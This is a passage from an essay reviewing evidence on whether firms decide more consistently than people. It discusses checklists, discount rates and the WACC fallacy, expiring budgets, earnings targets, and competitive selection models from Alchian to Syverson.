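Both approaches reduced many kinds of error. In one debiasing experiment, managers who had to think of reasons against their first impression were less influenced by an arbitrary starting figure when rating employees. An interactive game that combined training with feedback reduced several biases for up to three months. In a choice-architecture experiment, recruiters who compared several candidates gave more attention to past performance and less to gender than recruiters who saw one candidate at a time.

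Two of the results are relevant to companies that hold on to expensive acquisitions. People who learned to ignore sunk costs of money also became better at ignoring sunk costs of time, and vice versa. In another experiment, investors were less inclined to hold on to losing stocks when the screen showed the purchase price less prominently. A board considering the sale of a subsidiary could similarly leave the original purchase price out of its papers, though a chief executive who negotiated that price will probably remember it.

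There is much less evidence about companies than the number of experiments suggests. Only 29% of the experiments took place in the field, and many of those involved shoppers, diners or people saving for retirement. Only two examined group decisions, although companies make many of their important decisions in groups. Fasolo and colleagues also considered only articles in journals with at least average influence, which may be less likely to publish experiments that found no effect.

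None of the 100 experiments compared a debiasing method directly with a choice-architecture method, so a company can't learn from them which to choose. Fasolo and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that training suits unusual, complex decisions, and that choice architecture suits routine ones in which somebody already knows the better option. Combining the two isn't always better. In a 9,532-person experiment on choosing health insurance, training combined with a new way of sorting the plans did not have the desired effect.

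The review also leaves out experiments in which the best option depends on a person's own preferences, such as their attitude to risk, so it can't show whether a procedure would reduce the common ratio effect.

*Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* (Jackson and Schneider, 2013) tested checklists at 11 garages belonging to one American chain. At three garages, picked at random, the owner asked mechanics to complete a list of parts to inspect and to hand in the lists every week. These mechanics used the lists on about a third of cars, and their revenue rose by 20% relative to other mechanics'. When the experiment ended, they stopped using the lists and their revenue fell back to its old level.

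Forgetfulness doesn't fully explain this pattern. Jackson and Schneider calculated that thorough inspections paid off for the firm but not for the mechanics, who did the extra work for a commission of about 18%. The later version of the study, *Checklists and Worker Behavior* (2015), describes the lists as both a memory aid and a way to monitor workers. The experiment is good evidence that a monitored procedure can raise revenue, but weaker evidence that procedures correct faulty judgment. It didn't measure whether customers needed the additional repairs.

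### Reviewers with the same bias

Members of a review committee may make the same mistake as the person they are reviewing. *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* (Moore, Morris and Sim, 1998) examines why organizations often blame accidents on human error and replace employees instead of changing the equipment or the way the work is organized. It argues that people explain an accident by imagining how it might not have happened, and that the easiest change to imagine is often somebody acting differently. An investigator who thinks this way can reach the wrong conclusion even if she follows the procedure carefully. A critique of the Five Whys published by O'Reilly warns that the method can produce one neat chain of causes and leave an organization thinking it has improved when it hasn't.

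But reviewers can help even if they are no less biased than the proposer, as long as they make different errors. In the plant example, such reviewers would reduce *b*, the engineers' shared mistake. When Motorola set up teams to evaluate new products, it excluded anyone who had served on a team for a similar product, so that the new team would form its own view. The veterans then reviewed the new team's work. Guenzel's data suggested that a new chief executive can bring similar independence to a predecessor's acquisitions.

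A company can also give reviewers information that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as how long its last ten warehouses took to build. This may work better than telling them to watch for bias. Fasolo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who considered themselves much less biased than others benefited less from training. Experienced executives who are proud of their judgment may also benefit less.

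### Procedures that turn into rituals

People can fill in a form without thinking about the questions. Kahneman himself saw a "real risk" that procedures would demoralize people and make organizations more bureaucratic. He admitted that a fair amount of the advice in *Noise* was untested and therefore speculative. His best example of a procedure that helps was the structured job interview, in which interviewers score each quality separately before forming an overall opinion. It predicts performance better than an ordinary interview, though neither predicts it well.

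*Is This Really Kneaded?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a firm removes procedures. A German bakery chain with 145 stores used checklists for everything from when the bread came out of the oven to whether staff had smiled at customers. After surveying workers and managers, the researchers picked two checklists that seemed to take a lot of time and achieve little, and the chain dropped both in a random half of its stores. Sales there rose by 2.7%. Food waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers rated the stores no worse. Fewer store managers quit, but more unskilled workers did, perhaps because they had relied on the checklists for structure.

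Before the experiment, regional managers predicted which stores would benefit. Sales rose 5% in those stores and did not change in the others. The overall estimate is somewhat imprecise, but this difference suggests that the managers knew something useful about their stores that was missing from the company's uniform rules. The improvement seems to have come from greater trust and commitment among staff, since workers did not appear to gain from having more time.

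A company that suspects a procedure has become a ritual can suspend it in some places and compare the results, as the bakery chain did. The chain then abolished one of the two checklists everywhere, but restored the other because it helped staff coordinate production.

### Who adopts them

Companies that follow careful procedures may perform better because they are also better managed in other ways. A simple comparison with other companies would then overstate the effect of the procedures. Consultancies' surveys of their own clients about their decisions are particularly weak evidence, because an executive may remember the process behind a successful decision as more careful than it was, and the consultancy has advice to sell. McKinsey's article about Kahneman, for example, cites the firm's own research for the claim that large organizations often suffer from four biases, and recommends a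 remedy for each.

Surveys by researchers without a product to sell can have a similar weakness. *Executives Know Biases, So Why Do They Still Repeat Mistakes?* combines interviews, expert consultation and a survey of 120 executives. It concludes that organizational pressures make errors persist, and 94% of the participants endorsed its list of causes. This helps show what executives believe, but they might understandably prefer to blame the organization rather than themselves.

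Random assignment solves the problem of comparison. In the garages, Jackson and Schneider also avoided a subtler comparison problem by counting every car that came in during the test, because mechanics might have saved the checklists for cars that obviously needed work. Outsiders can also encourage useful practices that firms might not have adopted by themselves. *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* (Brahm et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms, in which encouraging owners and workers to collaborate on safety led to more training and to fewer and less severe accidents.

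These experiments measured revenue, sales and accidents, so they show that procedures can improve performance but give only indirect evidence about consistency. Random assignment also doesn't correct for the absence of companies that refuse to take part. The insurer let researchers compare its underwriters' prices, but a company whose managers would be embarrassed by the results has a reason not to allow such a comparison.

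## Do budgets, accounts and discount rates make a firm consistent?

Checklists and reviews each improve one kind of decision, but companies also use budgets, accounts and discount rates, which apply to almost all of their decisions. These tools are a strong reason to expect a firm to be more coherent than a person. Few people keep full accounts of their own finances, and hardly anyone works out whether a holiday or a new roof would be the better use of the same money.

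### What the tools could do

Accounts let managers compare unlike activities in one unit. Once accountants have recorded a training course and a ton of steel in dollars, a manager can ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

Suppose one division is spending its share of a firm's budget on projects that return 6% a year, while another has turned down equally risky projects that return 14%. Moving $1 million from the first division to the second raises annual profit by $80,000 without increasing the budget. Managers who have to divide a fixed budget therefore have a reason to keep moving money until the last dollar spent in each division earns the same return.

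A discount rate extends the comparison to money that arrives at different times. It is the minimum return a firm demands before it approves an investment, and managers often call it the hurdle rate. A firm with a discount rate of *r* treats a payment of *C* in *t* years as worth

*C* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

today, and approves a project if the payments are together worth more than the project costs. At 10%, $125 in a year is worth about $114 today, so the firm would rather wait for it than take $100 now. It would make the same choice if both payments were ten years further off, because it would divide both by the same number. The two business partners who changed their minds between exactly these sums couldn't have done so if they had agreed on one rate.

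According to surveys that Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, cite, about 90% of large firms use discount rates to make investment decisions. Textbooks tell a firm to set the rate equal to its cost of capital, the return that investors require for funding an activity of a given risk. For a whole company, this is a weighted average of what lenders and shareholders require. Suppose a company gets a quarter of its funding from lenders at 7.5% and the rest from shareholders who require 10%. It pays tax at 20% but can deduct the interest, so its cost of capital is

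0.25 × 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.75 × 10% = 9%.

### One rate for safe and risky projects

The 9% is an average over everything the company does, yet most firms apply a single rate to all their projects. Suppose this company considers two projects that each cost $100 million and pay a steady income forever. Investors require a return of only 6% on the safer project, because its income hardly depends on the economy, and 12% on the riskier one.

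| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $7 million | $11 million |
| Return investors require | 6% | 12% |
| Value to investors | $116.7 million | $91.7 million |
| Value at the company's 9% rate | $77.8 million | $122.2 million |
| Company's decision | Reject | Accept |

The company gives up a gain of $16.7 million and takes a loss of $8.3 million, so it ends up $25 million worse off than if it had done the reverse. A trader who understood the rule could profit from it. If the company already owned the safe project, it would, by its own calculation, be willing to sell it for $80 million, although investors would pay $116.7 million.

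Every manager here applied the same rule, and an owner who cared only about average returns could coherently approve of it. But this company raises money from investors who charge more for bearing risk, and it aims to maximize its value to them. To do that, it has to charge every project the same price per unit of risk, rather than require the same return from every project as the rule does.

### What conglomerates build and buy

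In *The WACC Fallacy*, Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2015) looked for this mistake in companies that operate in several industries. (WACC is the weighted average cost of capital.) They couldn't see which discount rates the companies used, so they looked for the investment pattern that a single rate would produce. A company that judges all its divisions by a rate that suits the largest one can be expected to invest too much in smaller divisions that are riskier than the largest and too little in those that are safer.

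Krüger and his coauthors measured risk by beta, which describes how strongly the value of a business moves with the stock market. When the market rises or falls by 10%, the value of a business with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise or fall by 15%. Shareholders can't avoid this risk by owning many companies, so they demand a higher return for it. The researchers estimated each division's beta from the share prices of companies in its industry. Their data covered about 750 diversified companies a year from 1987 to 2007, and the largest division accounted for 73% of sales on average.

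Smaller divisions invested more when their beta was above that of the largest division, and less when it was below. If a smaller division's beta were higher by 0.35, a typical difference, the company's discount rate would be about 1.4 percentage points too low for that division. A difference of that size was associated with an investment rate 0.6 percentage points higher, about a tenth of the average rate.

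The pattern was about twice as strong in fast-growing industries as in slow-growing ones, as one would expect from the arithmetic. At a discount rate *r*, a yearly income that starts at *C* and grows forever at a rate *g* is worth *C*/(*r* − *g*). Without growth, discounting at 8% instead of 10% raises the value of a dollar a year from $10 to $12.50, an error of 25%. If the income grows at 4% a year, the value rises from $16.67 to $25, an error of 50%.

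Ordinary business links between the divisions do not seem to explain the relation. For example, when a toy company that owns trucks finds it cheaper to raise money, it may build more toys and then need more trucks to deliver them. But the relation was just as strong after Krüger and colleagues accounted for how much the largest division was investing, and it was no stronger between divisions whose industries trade heavily with each other.

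The study estimated the cost of this mistake from acquisitions. A low-risk company that values a high-risk target at its own discount rate will tend to pay too much. In 6,366 purchases of businesses in other industries, the buyer's shares did worse over the seven days around the announcement when the buyer's industry had a lower beta than the target's. The difference was about 0.8% of the buyer's market value, or $16 million for an average buyer worth $2 billion, which is 8% of the price of an average target. In 627 deals between listed companies, which were much larger, the estimated loss was about $170 million per deal, or 9% of the target's value.

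These shortfalls are relative to other deals, and in the larger sample investors on average welcomed even the purchases of riskier businesses. The estimate also assumes that investors don't make the buyer's mistake. They don't have to value every merger correctly, but if they too judged a risky target by the buyer's low discount rate, their reaction to the announcement would not show the loss.

### Rates that hardly move

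Even if a company chooses the right discount rate, that rate will be wrong once its cost of capital changes. To find out how quickly firms adjust, Gormsen and Huber studied what managers told investors on conference calls between 2002 and 2021. They and a team of assistants went through 74,000 paragraphs by hand and recorded figures for about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries. In early 2014, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%.

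When a firm's estimate of its own cost of capital changed, its discount rate didn't move, on average, over periods shorter than two years. Over three to four years, a rise of 1 percentage point in the cost of capital went with a rise of 0.25 points in the discount rate. The relation was close to one-to-one only over periods of more than ten years. Suppose a firm has a discount rate of 12% and its cost of capital falls from 9% to 7%. If it behaves like the average firm, its discount rate will be about 11.5% three or four years later, so it will still reject a project that returns 11%. It would accept the project if it had cut its discount rate by the full 2 points, to 10%.

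Firms often choose to keep their old discount rate even when they know their cost of capital has changed. In their research summary *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), Gormsen and Huber report that after one to two years, about 65% of firms had revised their estimate of the cost of capital, but only about 15% had changed their discount rate.

The average gap between US firms' discount rates and their cost of capital widened by about 2.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2021, and each extra point was associated with an investment rate 0.8 points lower over the following year. Gormsen and Huber calculate that the wider gap can account for most of the shortfall in US investment since 2002 relative to what standard theory predicts from firms' rising market values.

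A firm that keeps its hurdle rate at 12% for ten years treats this year's proposals like last year's, which seems fair to the people who make them. But its decisions are inconsistent with its cost of capital if it pays 7% for money and rejects projects that would return 11%.

Inflation can produce a clearer contradiction. Firms usually state their discount rates without adjusting for inflation. A project that earns 9% a year after inflation returns about 11.2% before adjustment if prices rise by 2% a year, and about 13.4% if they rise by 4%. A firm with a fixed hurdle rate of 12% rejects the project in the first case and accepts it in the second, although its real return is the same. Gormsen and Huber found that firms with stickier discount rates invested more when expected inflation rose. Similarly, the laboratory groups' choices depended on whether the experimenter described the same outcome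 as a gain or a loss.

The gap also has a more innocent explanation. Many firms leave head office costs out of their project calculations and raise the discount rate to make up for it. Firms that included all their overheads had discount rates much closer to their cost of capital, though still higher. Like the airline's inflated forecasts, the high rate compensates for an error elsewhere. But it is a crude remedy, because it penalizes distant income much more than income that arrives soon, and head office costs are unlikely to follow that pattern. Raising the rate from 9% to 12%, for example, lowers the value of a payment due in one year by less than 3% and that of a payment due in ten years by 24%.

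A firm can also apply an inaccurate discount rate consistently. It can't look up its cost of capital, because nobody can observe what shareholders expect to earn. Gormsen and Huber (2024), in *Firms' Perceived Cost of Capital*, found that market-based estimates of expected returns explained little of the variation between firms' own estimates of their cost of capital. Firms with higher estimates invested less and earned more on what they invested. Some firms therefore turn down better projects than others accept. In a standard model, these differences lower the whole economy's productivity by 5%, even if every firm follows its own rate perfectly.

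### Capital that follows the organization chart

Researchers have noticed that when head offices divide their investment budget among divisions, they tend to take money from those that do well and give it to those that do badly. The usual explanation has been a conflict of interest between headquarters and division managers, who bargain over money as they do over goals. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, instead see it as part of a more general tendency to spread capital evenly over however many divisions there are.

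Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the result depends on how the options are divided. Suppose a company has $120 million to invest and three divisions, which make cars, tires and batteries. An even split gives each division $40 million. The company then separates its car division into one for small cars and one for large cars. An even split now gives each of the four divisions $30 million, so the total for cars rises to $60 million, while tires and batteries each drop to $30 million. The markets and factories haven't changed, so no stable ranking of the investments can explain both budgets. A manager who wants more money for cars can get it by asking for a reorganization.

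The two explanations make different predictions. If division managers get money by lobbying, powerful ones should do well whatever the number of divisions. If head office is drawn to equal shares, its allocation should change when it splits or merges divisions, even if the same people remain in charge. But real companies often reorganize because their prospects have changed, so a later change in a company's budget doesn't prove that the new structure caused it.

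### Twenty-three managers and one chief executive

Dividing a company into accounts can also make it too cautious. The economist Richard Thaler tells of teaching a class for executives of a print media company. As the business blog Enterprise Garage retells it, he asked 23 division heads whether they would accept an investment with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million. Three said yes. He then asked the chief executive how many of the projects he would want if their results were independent, and the chief executive said all of them.

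The chief executive judged the company's interests better than the managers did. Each project is worth $500,000 on average, so all 23 are worth $11.5 million. The company would lose money overall only if seven or fewer succeeded, which has a less than 5% chance of happening. The three projects the managers would have accepted are worth $1.5 million together and have a 12.5% chance of an overall loss. By letting each manager decide alone, the company would have given up $10 million on average and taken a higher chance of losing money.

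The managers had good personal reasons to refuse. In the Outlook Business interview *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly*, where he gives the number of managers as 22, Thaler recalled asking one of them why he had said no. The man replied that success might earn him a pat on the back or a small bonus, while failure could get him fired. Because each division had its own results, a loss would appear beside one manager's name even if the company as a whole made a large profit. The chief executive could have changed the answer by promising to judge the managers on the quality of their decisions and to bear the losses himself.

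The story illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. The managers were raising their hands in a classroom, with no money at stake. The chief executive's answer also depends on the projects being independent. If they were all bets on the same advertising market, the company would have an even chance of losing $23 million, and some caution would be reasonable.

### Money that expires

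Budgets create an inconsistency of their own when unspent money has to be returned at the end of the year. Suppose a government agency receives $100 million and needs about half of it every six months. In the first half of the year it spends only $45 million, in case there is an emergency later. If there is no emergency, it has $55 million left for $50 million of needs. It spends the last $5 million on furniture that it values at $2 million, because it would get nothing for returning the money.

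Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this reasoning on 14.6 million US federal government purchases made between 2004 and 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. The increase was larger for building repairs, office equipment and furnishings, which agencies can more easily buy at short notice or do without. One Defense Department employee described merchants camping outside contracting offices on September 30, the final day, in case any money was left for them.

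Spending late in the year is not necessarily bad, so Liebman and Mahoney also examined the quality of 686 large IT projects that cost $130 billion altogether. The government's ratings of these projects were based on cost, timeliness and the assessment of each agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating compared with other projects.

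A federal agency with one stable set of preferences would value a dollar about equally on September 30, when the fiscal year ends, and on October 1. Under an expiring budget, it treats a dollar as almost worthless on September 30 and as scarce the next day. The officials are responding to a rule that Congress uses to keep control of public money, not acting out of confusion. They might manage their own savings sensibly.

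A small change in the rule may remove much of the waste. The Department of Justice had special permission to carry unspent technology money into the next year. Its technology spending did not jump at the end of the year, and quality did not fall, though this evidence comes from a single agency with few contracts. In a simulation, Liebman and Mahoney estimated that if all agencies could carry money over, Congress could get the same value from as little as 87 cents on the dollar, and that a three-month grace period would bring almost three-quarters of the benefit. But if Congress cut an agency's next budget by the amount it had saved, the agency would again have no reason to save.

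It is uncertain how far this applies to companies. Many give their departments annual budgets that work the same way, but unlike government agencies, companies have owners who gain directly when someone finds the waste. Liebman and Mahoney knew of no earlier economic study of wasteful year-end spending in governments or private organizations. The closest private parallel they mention is Paul Oyer's (1998) finding that the pay contracts of salespeople and executives lead companies to sell more at the end of their fiscal years. For example, a salesperson who needs $50,000 more in sales by the end of December to earn a bonus has a reason to offer a customer a discount for ordering before January.

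### Projects given up for the quarterly report

Accounts can have a similar effect on a whole company when its managers have promised investors a particular profit. Suppose a company has forecast a quarterly profit of $50 million and is on course for $49 million. It can meet the forecast by cancelling a $1 million advertising campaign that would have brought in $1.3 million the following quarter. If it had been on course for $53 million, it would have run the campaign, even though the advertising was worth the same in both cases.

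John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 finance executives for a 2005 study. More than half said they would delay a new project to meet an earnings target, even if the delay cost the company a little of its value. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet a target. Executives have little reason to invent such an unflattering habit, but the survey didn't measure how often they do this or how much their companies lose.

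Giving up $300,000 to avoid missing a forecast is harder to classify than year-end spending. If investors severely punish a company for narrowly missing its forecast, the sacrifice might serve its current shareholders. The managers could then be acting coherently in response to investors who rely too heavily on a single number.

### Is a simple rule the best a firm can do?

On the calls that Gormsen and Huber studied, managers often argued that keeping their discount rates fixed protects investors by preventing empire building, in which managers expand a business for their own benefit. The argument is a serious one, even though the managers were talking to investors and so had a motive to present inertia as discipline.

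The company rejected the safe division's project at a discount rate of 9%. If the division's head can persuade head office to use 6%, the project's calculated value rises by $39 million, although the project itself hasn't improved. The right rate for her project is 6%, but every other division head has the same incentive to describe their business as safe, and head office may be unable to tell who is right.

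Suppose the company introduces separate rates, and the head of the risky division persuades it to lower his from 12% to 8%. The company now accepts the safe project and gains $16.7 million. It still accepts the risky project and loses $8.3 million. But at 8% it also accepts another risky $100 million project that returns only 8.5%, which it would have rejected under the single rate. Investors value that income at $70.8 million, so the company loses a further $29.2 million. Its total loss is $20.8 million, compared with $8.3 million under the single rate, so one manager's lobbying is enough to make separate rates worse than a single one.

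Dividing capital evenly has a similar defense. In *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, Brusco and Panunzi present a model in which managers like having money to invest. If head office always moves funds to the most profitable division, a manager who expects to lose the money her division earns has less reason to earn it. A company might therefore do better by promising to leave some money where it was earned, even when another division could use it more profitably. The model shows that this is possible, but not that real companies divide their capital for this reason.

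The findings on single discount rates fit the defense only partly. Krüger and colleagues found smaller distortions where a mistake would cost more, such as in relatively large divisions and in companies whose divisions differ widely in risk. The distortion was also smaller when the chief executive owned more than 1% of the company. If firms kept a single rate because separate ones were expensive to administer, they would make exceptions in these cases. But they would also make exceptions if managers didn't bother to learn the correct method until enough money was at stake.

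Other findings suggest plain error. The distortion was largest between 1987 and 1996 and then declined, as more managers learned modern finance. Krüger and colleagues also cite later research that found less of it in companies whose chief executives had financial expertise. There is no obvious reason why lobbying would have become less of a problem over the same years, although a fall in the return investors demand for risk could also have produced the decline.

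Using a single company-wide discount rate is hardest to defend for acquisitions. Senior executives consider them one at a time, usually with paid advisers and a separate valuation of each target. Working out a suitable rate for one target would cost very little compared with $16 million, and it wouldn't oblige the company to renegotiate every division's rate.

A uniform discount rate may even result from the internal politics it is supposed to prevent. Krüger and colleagues found clearer evidence of underinvestment in safe divisions than of overinvestment in risky ones. A powerful core division in a risky industry would want this result, because imposing its own high rate on the other divisions leaves more money for itself. But the two effects were similar in size, and the data weren't enough to establish that they differed.

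Separate discount rates for each division are practical for at least some companies. Since 2016, some of the largest energy companies have applied lower rates to their greener divisions, such as renewable power, according to Gormsen and Huber. A company worried that division heads will lobby over their rates could base them on figures the division heads can't influence, such as the betas of other companies in each industry. Krüger and colleagues used this method to estimate each division's risk from outside the company.

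If the defense is right for some firms, their owners are like those who appoint a bold chief executive and knowingly accept a few bad mergers. An outsider who saw only that such a firm rejected the 7% project and accepted the 11% project couldn't tell it from one where nobody had thought about risk.

How much a rigid rule hurts a firm also depends on its competitors. Gormsen and Huber found that since 2002, firms with more market power had kept their discount rates stable and let the gap between those rates and their cost of capital grow, while firms with little market power had not substantially widened the gap. They suggest that a stable rate has advantages for every firm, but that a firm without market power can't demand returns far above its cost of capital for long.

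## Does competition press harder on firms than on people?

Firms' discount rates vary with their market power, which suggests that competition can correct some inconsistencies that a firm's own procedures don't. But competition can explain why people are still inconsistent only if it corrects firms more than it corrects people.

### Who bears the loss

*Irrationality-proofness* (Mandler 2013) models how competition presses harder on firms than on people. An irrational consumer in the model buys things she likes less than others she could have bought with the same income. She is worse off, but she can make the same mistake next year. As Mandler writes, "Error-prone consumers have the room to persist in their mistakes." An irrational firm can persist only if it doesn't make a loss. If efficient firms can make any number of chairs for $50 each, competition will push the price down to $50, and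 a firm whose chairs cost $52 will lose $2 on each one until it closes.

The result holds only if efficient firms can make everything the inefficient ones make and can expand without raising their costs. The second condition fails for a mine with an unusually rich seam, because its rivals can't dig another like it. The mine can therefore waste part of its profit every year and stay in business. A government can also keep an inefficient firm in business by paying it compensation.

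Companies are also more exposed than people in other ways. A manufacturer may buy and sell thousands of times a week, often with people whose job is to find a supplier who charges too little. Its accounts record the results, its bank can refuse to renew a loan, and another company can buy it and replace its managers. Most people, by contrast, buy a house only a few times in their lives. The professor who paid the dean $60 to end up with her original contract will hardly notice the loss.

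Employers also bear the losses from many of their employees' mistakes. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) points out that firms receive profits and losses, while individuals generally receive only the rewards that an organization's accounts and incentives pass on to them. An underwriter who charges too little for a policy costs the insurer money but still receives her usual salary.

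### Survival without foresight

Economists have long used competition to explain how firms could behave rationally without rational managers. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) noted that managers can't simply choose the most profitable action, because each action could lead to many different results. He argued that economists could still predict which kinds of firm would survive.

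To illustrate this, he imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has gas stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. These travelers were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If someone moved the gas stations to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveler had changed course.

The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose wages rise and every manager says this has no effect on how many people they employ. Firms that happen to use less labor now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The average firm in the industry will then use less labor, as standard theory predicts, even though no manager decided to cut back.

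In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that a business will prosper and expand whenever its behavior happens to match the rational pursuit of profit, and will otherwise tend to lose resources (quoted in Blume and Easley 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). On this view, economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, whether their managers acted from calculation, habit or chance.

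*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) notes that Alchian's claim was much milder. A firm has to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit, and to do that it only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared competition to a race, which somebody wins "even if all the competitors loaf." If every airline on a route sets its fares through departments that don't coordinate, this inconsistency won't put any of them out of business.

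He also warned against treating long survival as proof of good decisions. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players' wins are equal again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so games would continue after a thousand years. We can therefore infer little about a company's decisions from its hundredth anniversary unless we know how many similar companies started out and what risks they took.

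### What selection needs

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, tested Friedman's argument by building models of an industry in which some firms grow and others shrink. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that the conclusion turned out to depend on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned. The main requirements are these:

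- **Variation.** Some firm has to try the profitable behavior before competition can favor it.
- **Retention.** A firm that succeeds has to go on doing what made it successful.
- **Growth.** Profitable firms have to expand at the expense of the others.
- **Stability.** Conditions have to stay similar for long enough that yesterday's successful behavior is still successful tomorrow.

The random behavior in Alchian's simplest example does not meet the retention condition. If a firm picks a new price at random every month, its profit in March doesn't help predict its profit in April. According to Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, Winter therefore separated a firm's actions from the rules that produce them, such as a rule for setting prices, and assumed that the rules last. The department store that always divided its costs by 0.6 satisfies this assumption. An organization that fits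 the garbage can model may not, because its decisions depend on who happens to be present.

Even when profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink, firms with poor decision rules can survive. Suppose one bakery works out its most profitable output whenever prices change, and another always bakes 1,000 loaves a day. If 1,000 is the most profitable number at current prices, both bakeries earn the same profit and survive. When flour becomes more expensive and the most profitable number falls to 800, only the first bakery adjusts. An economist who had inferred from their survival that both were maximizing profit would wrongly predict that the second would also cut its output. Similarly, a firm's decisions may be consistent in every situation it has faced so far but contradict each other in a new one.

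Selection through differences in growth can be slow. Suppose two firms start with the same capital and reinvest everything they earn. One earns 10% a year, and the other earns 8% because its departments work against each other. If these returns don't change, the first firm will be twice as large as the second after 38 years and will hold 90% of their combined capital after about 120 years. If inconsistency lowers the second firm's return by only a tenth of a percentage point, to 9.9%, the first firm will take about 2,400 years to reach 90%. Selection is much faster when competition lowers prices so far that the weaker firm makes a loss, as in Mandler's model.

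In a model where firms can grow only by reinvesting their own profits, Blume and Easley found that profit-maximizing firms drive out the others under reasonable conditions. But owners' patience also matters. A firm that earns 10% grows by 5% a year if its owners withdraw half of the profit, while a firm that earns 8% grows by 6% if its owners withdraw only a quarter.

Blume and Easley found that outside investors can hinder selection among firms rather than speed it up by moving money to the better ones. If all investors judge firms correctly, they never fund bad ones, so there are no bad firms for competition to eliminate. If investors disagree, some will fund firms that don't maximize profit. Those investors needn't run out of money, and in some of their examples they become richer and keep those firms in business indefinitely.

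Market power creates a different problem. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm can improve its chance of outlasting its competitors by hurting them more than it hurts itself. Suppose two quarries supply a town and each earns $10 million a year. One cuts its price, which reduces its own profit to $8 million and its rival's to $5 million. It no longer maximizes its profit, but it now has more to reinvest than its rival.

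Selection also depends on firms' results so far. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* describes a model by Daniel Levinthal and Hart Posen that compares two ways of developing a business. Some firms perfect the technology first, while others develop technology, manufacturing and marketing together. The first approach produces quick gains, so more of these firms survive an early review by investors. But among the survivors, the firms that developed all three together perform better on average. Early selection can therefore remove many of the firms whose parts would eventually have fitted together best.

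Luck makes selection even less reliable. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens in which luck lasts for some time and is occasionally extreme. Very good results then increasingly reflect luck instead of skill, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

### Orderly markets without rational shoppers

Friedman's main evidence that firms maximize profit was that economists' predictions kept coming true. In 1962, Gary Becker showed that at least one of the most important predictions would come true even if people chose at random.

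Suppose a thousand shoppers each have $60 to spend on onions and rice, and each divides the money at random, with every division equally likely. On average they spend $30 on onions, which buys 30 pounds at $1 a pound but only 15 pounds if the price doubles to $2. Some shoppers will buy more onions than before, but the group buys less because its money doesn't go as far.

Shoppers who choose at random can even pass a test of consistency as a group. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another won't buy the second when she could have afforded the first. Individual random shoppers can easily violate this axiom, but Peck (2006) explains in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer* that with two goods, their average purchases satisfy it.

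Becker's argument about producers relied on losses instead of budgets. As *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains it, more ways of producing something become profitable as its price rises, and no producer can run at a loss forever. Supply therefore rises and falls with the price, even if no manager is trying to maximize anything.

Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational." Sundstrom (2014), who quotes the line, cautions that a downward-sloping demand curve doesn't make a market efficient. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, likewise argue that Becker's result supports the claim that markets are orderly but not the claim that they are optimal. For example, a shopper who buys at random will end up with some goods they dislike.

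This result helps explain how markets can be orderly even when people are inconsistent. But it also removes a reason to think that firms are consistent, because an industry can respond to prices in the expected way whether or not its firms decide coherently.

One reply to Becker gives firms a larger role. According to Econlib, Israel Kirzner argued in 1962 that a market can't reach equilibrium if everyone takes prices as given, so at least some participants must act purposefully. Buyers can be as random as Becker imagined, but someone has to notice when goods aren't selling and change the price, and in most shops that person works for the seller.

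### Twice the output from the same inputs

Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry, which it would not if competition quickly removed the badly run ones. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces on average 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile with the same measured inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

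Some of the productivity gap comes from how researchers measure it. They often measure output by sales, so a plant that can charge high prices looks productive, and they can't fully account for the quality of machines and workers. But the differences tend to last for years, which random error would not explain.

Less productive plants are more likely to close, and Syverson showed in a 2004 study of ready-mixed concrete that competition affects which plants survive. Wet concrete hardens on the road, so a plant competes only with others nearby, and Syverson could compare hundreds of local markets for almost the same product. Where plants were close together and builders could easily switch supplier, average productivity was higher and there were fewer very unproductive plants.

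The study supports the idea that competition disciplines firms and shows how much that discipline varies by location. A concrete plant with no rival within an hour's drive may face little more competitive pressure than a household does.

### Why the mill owners hadn't cleaned up

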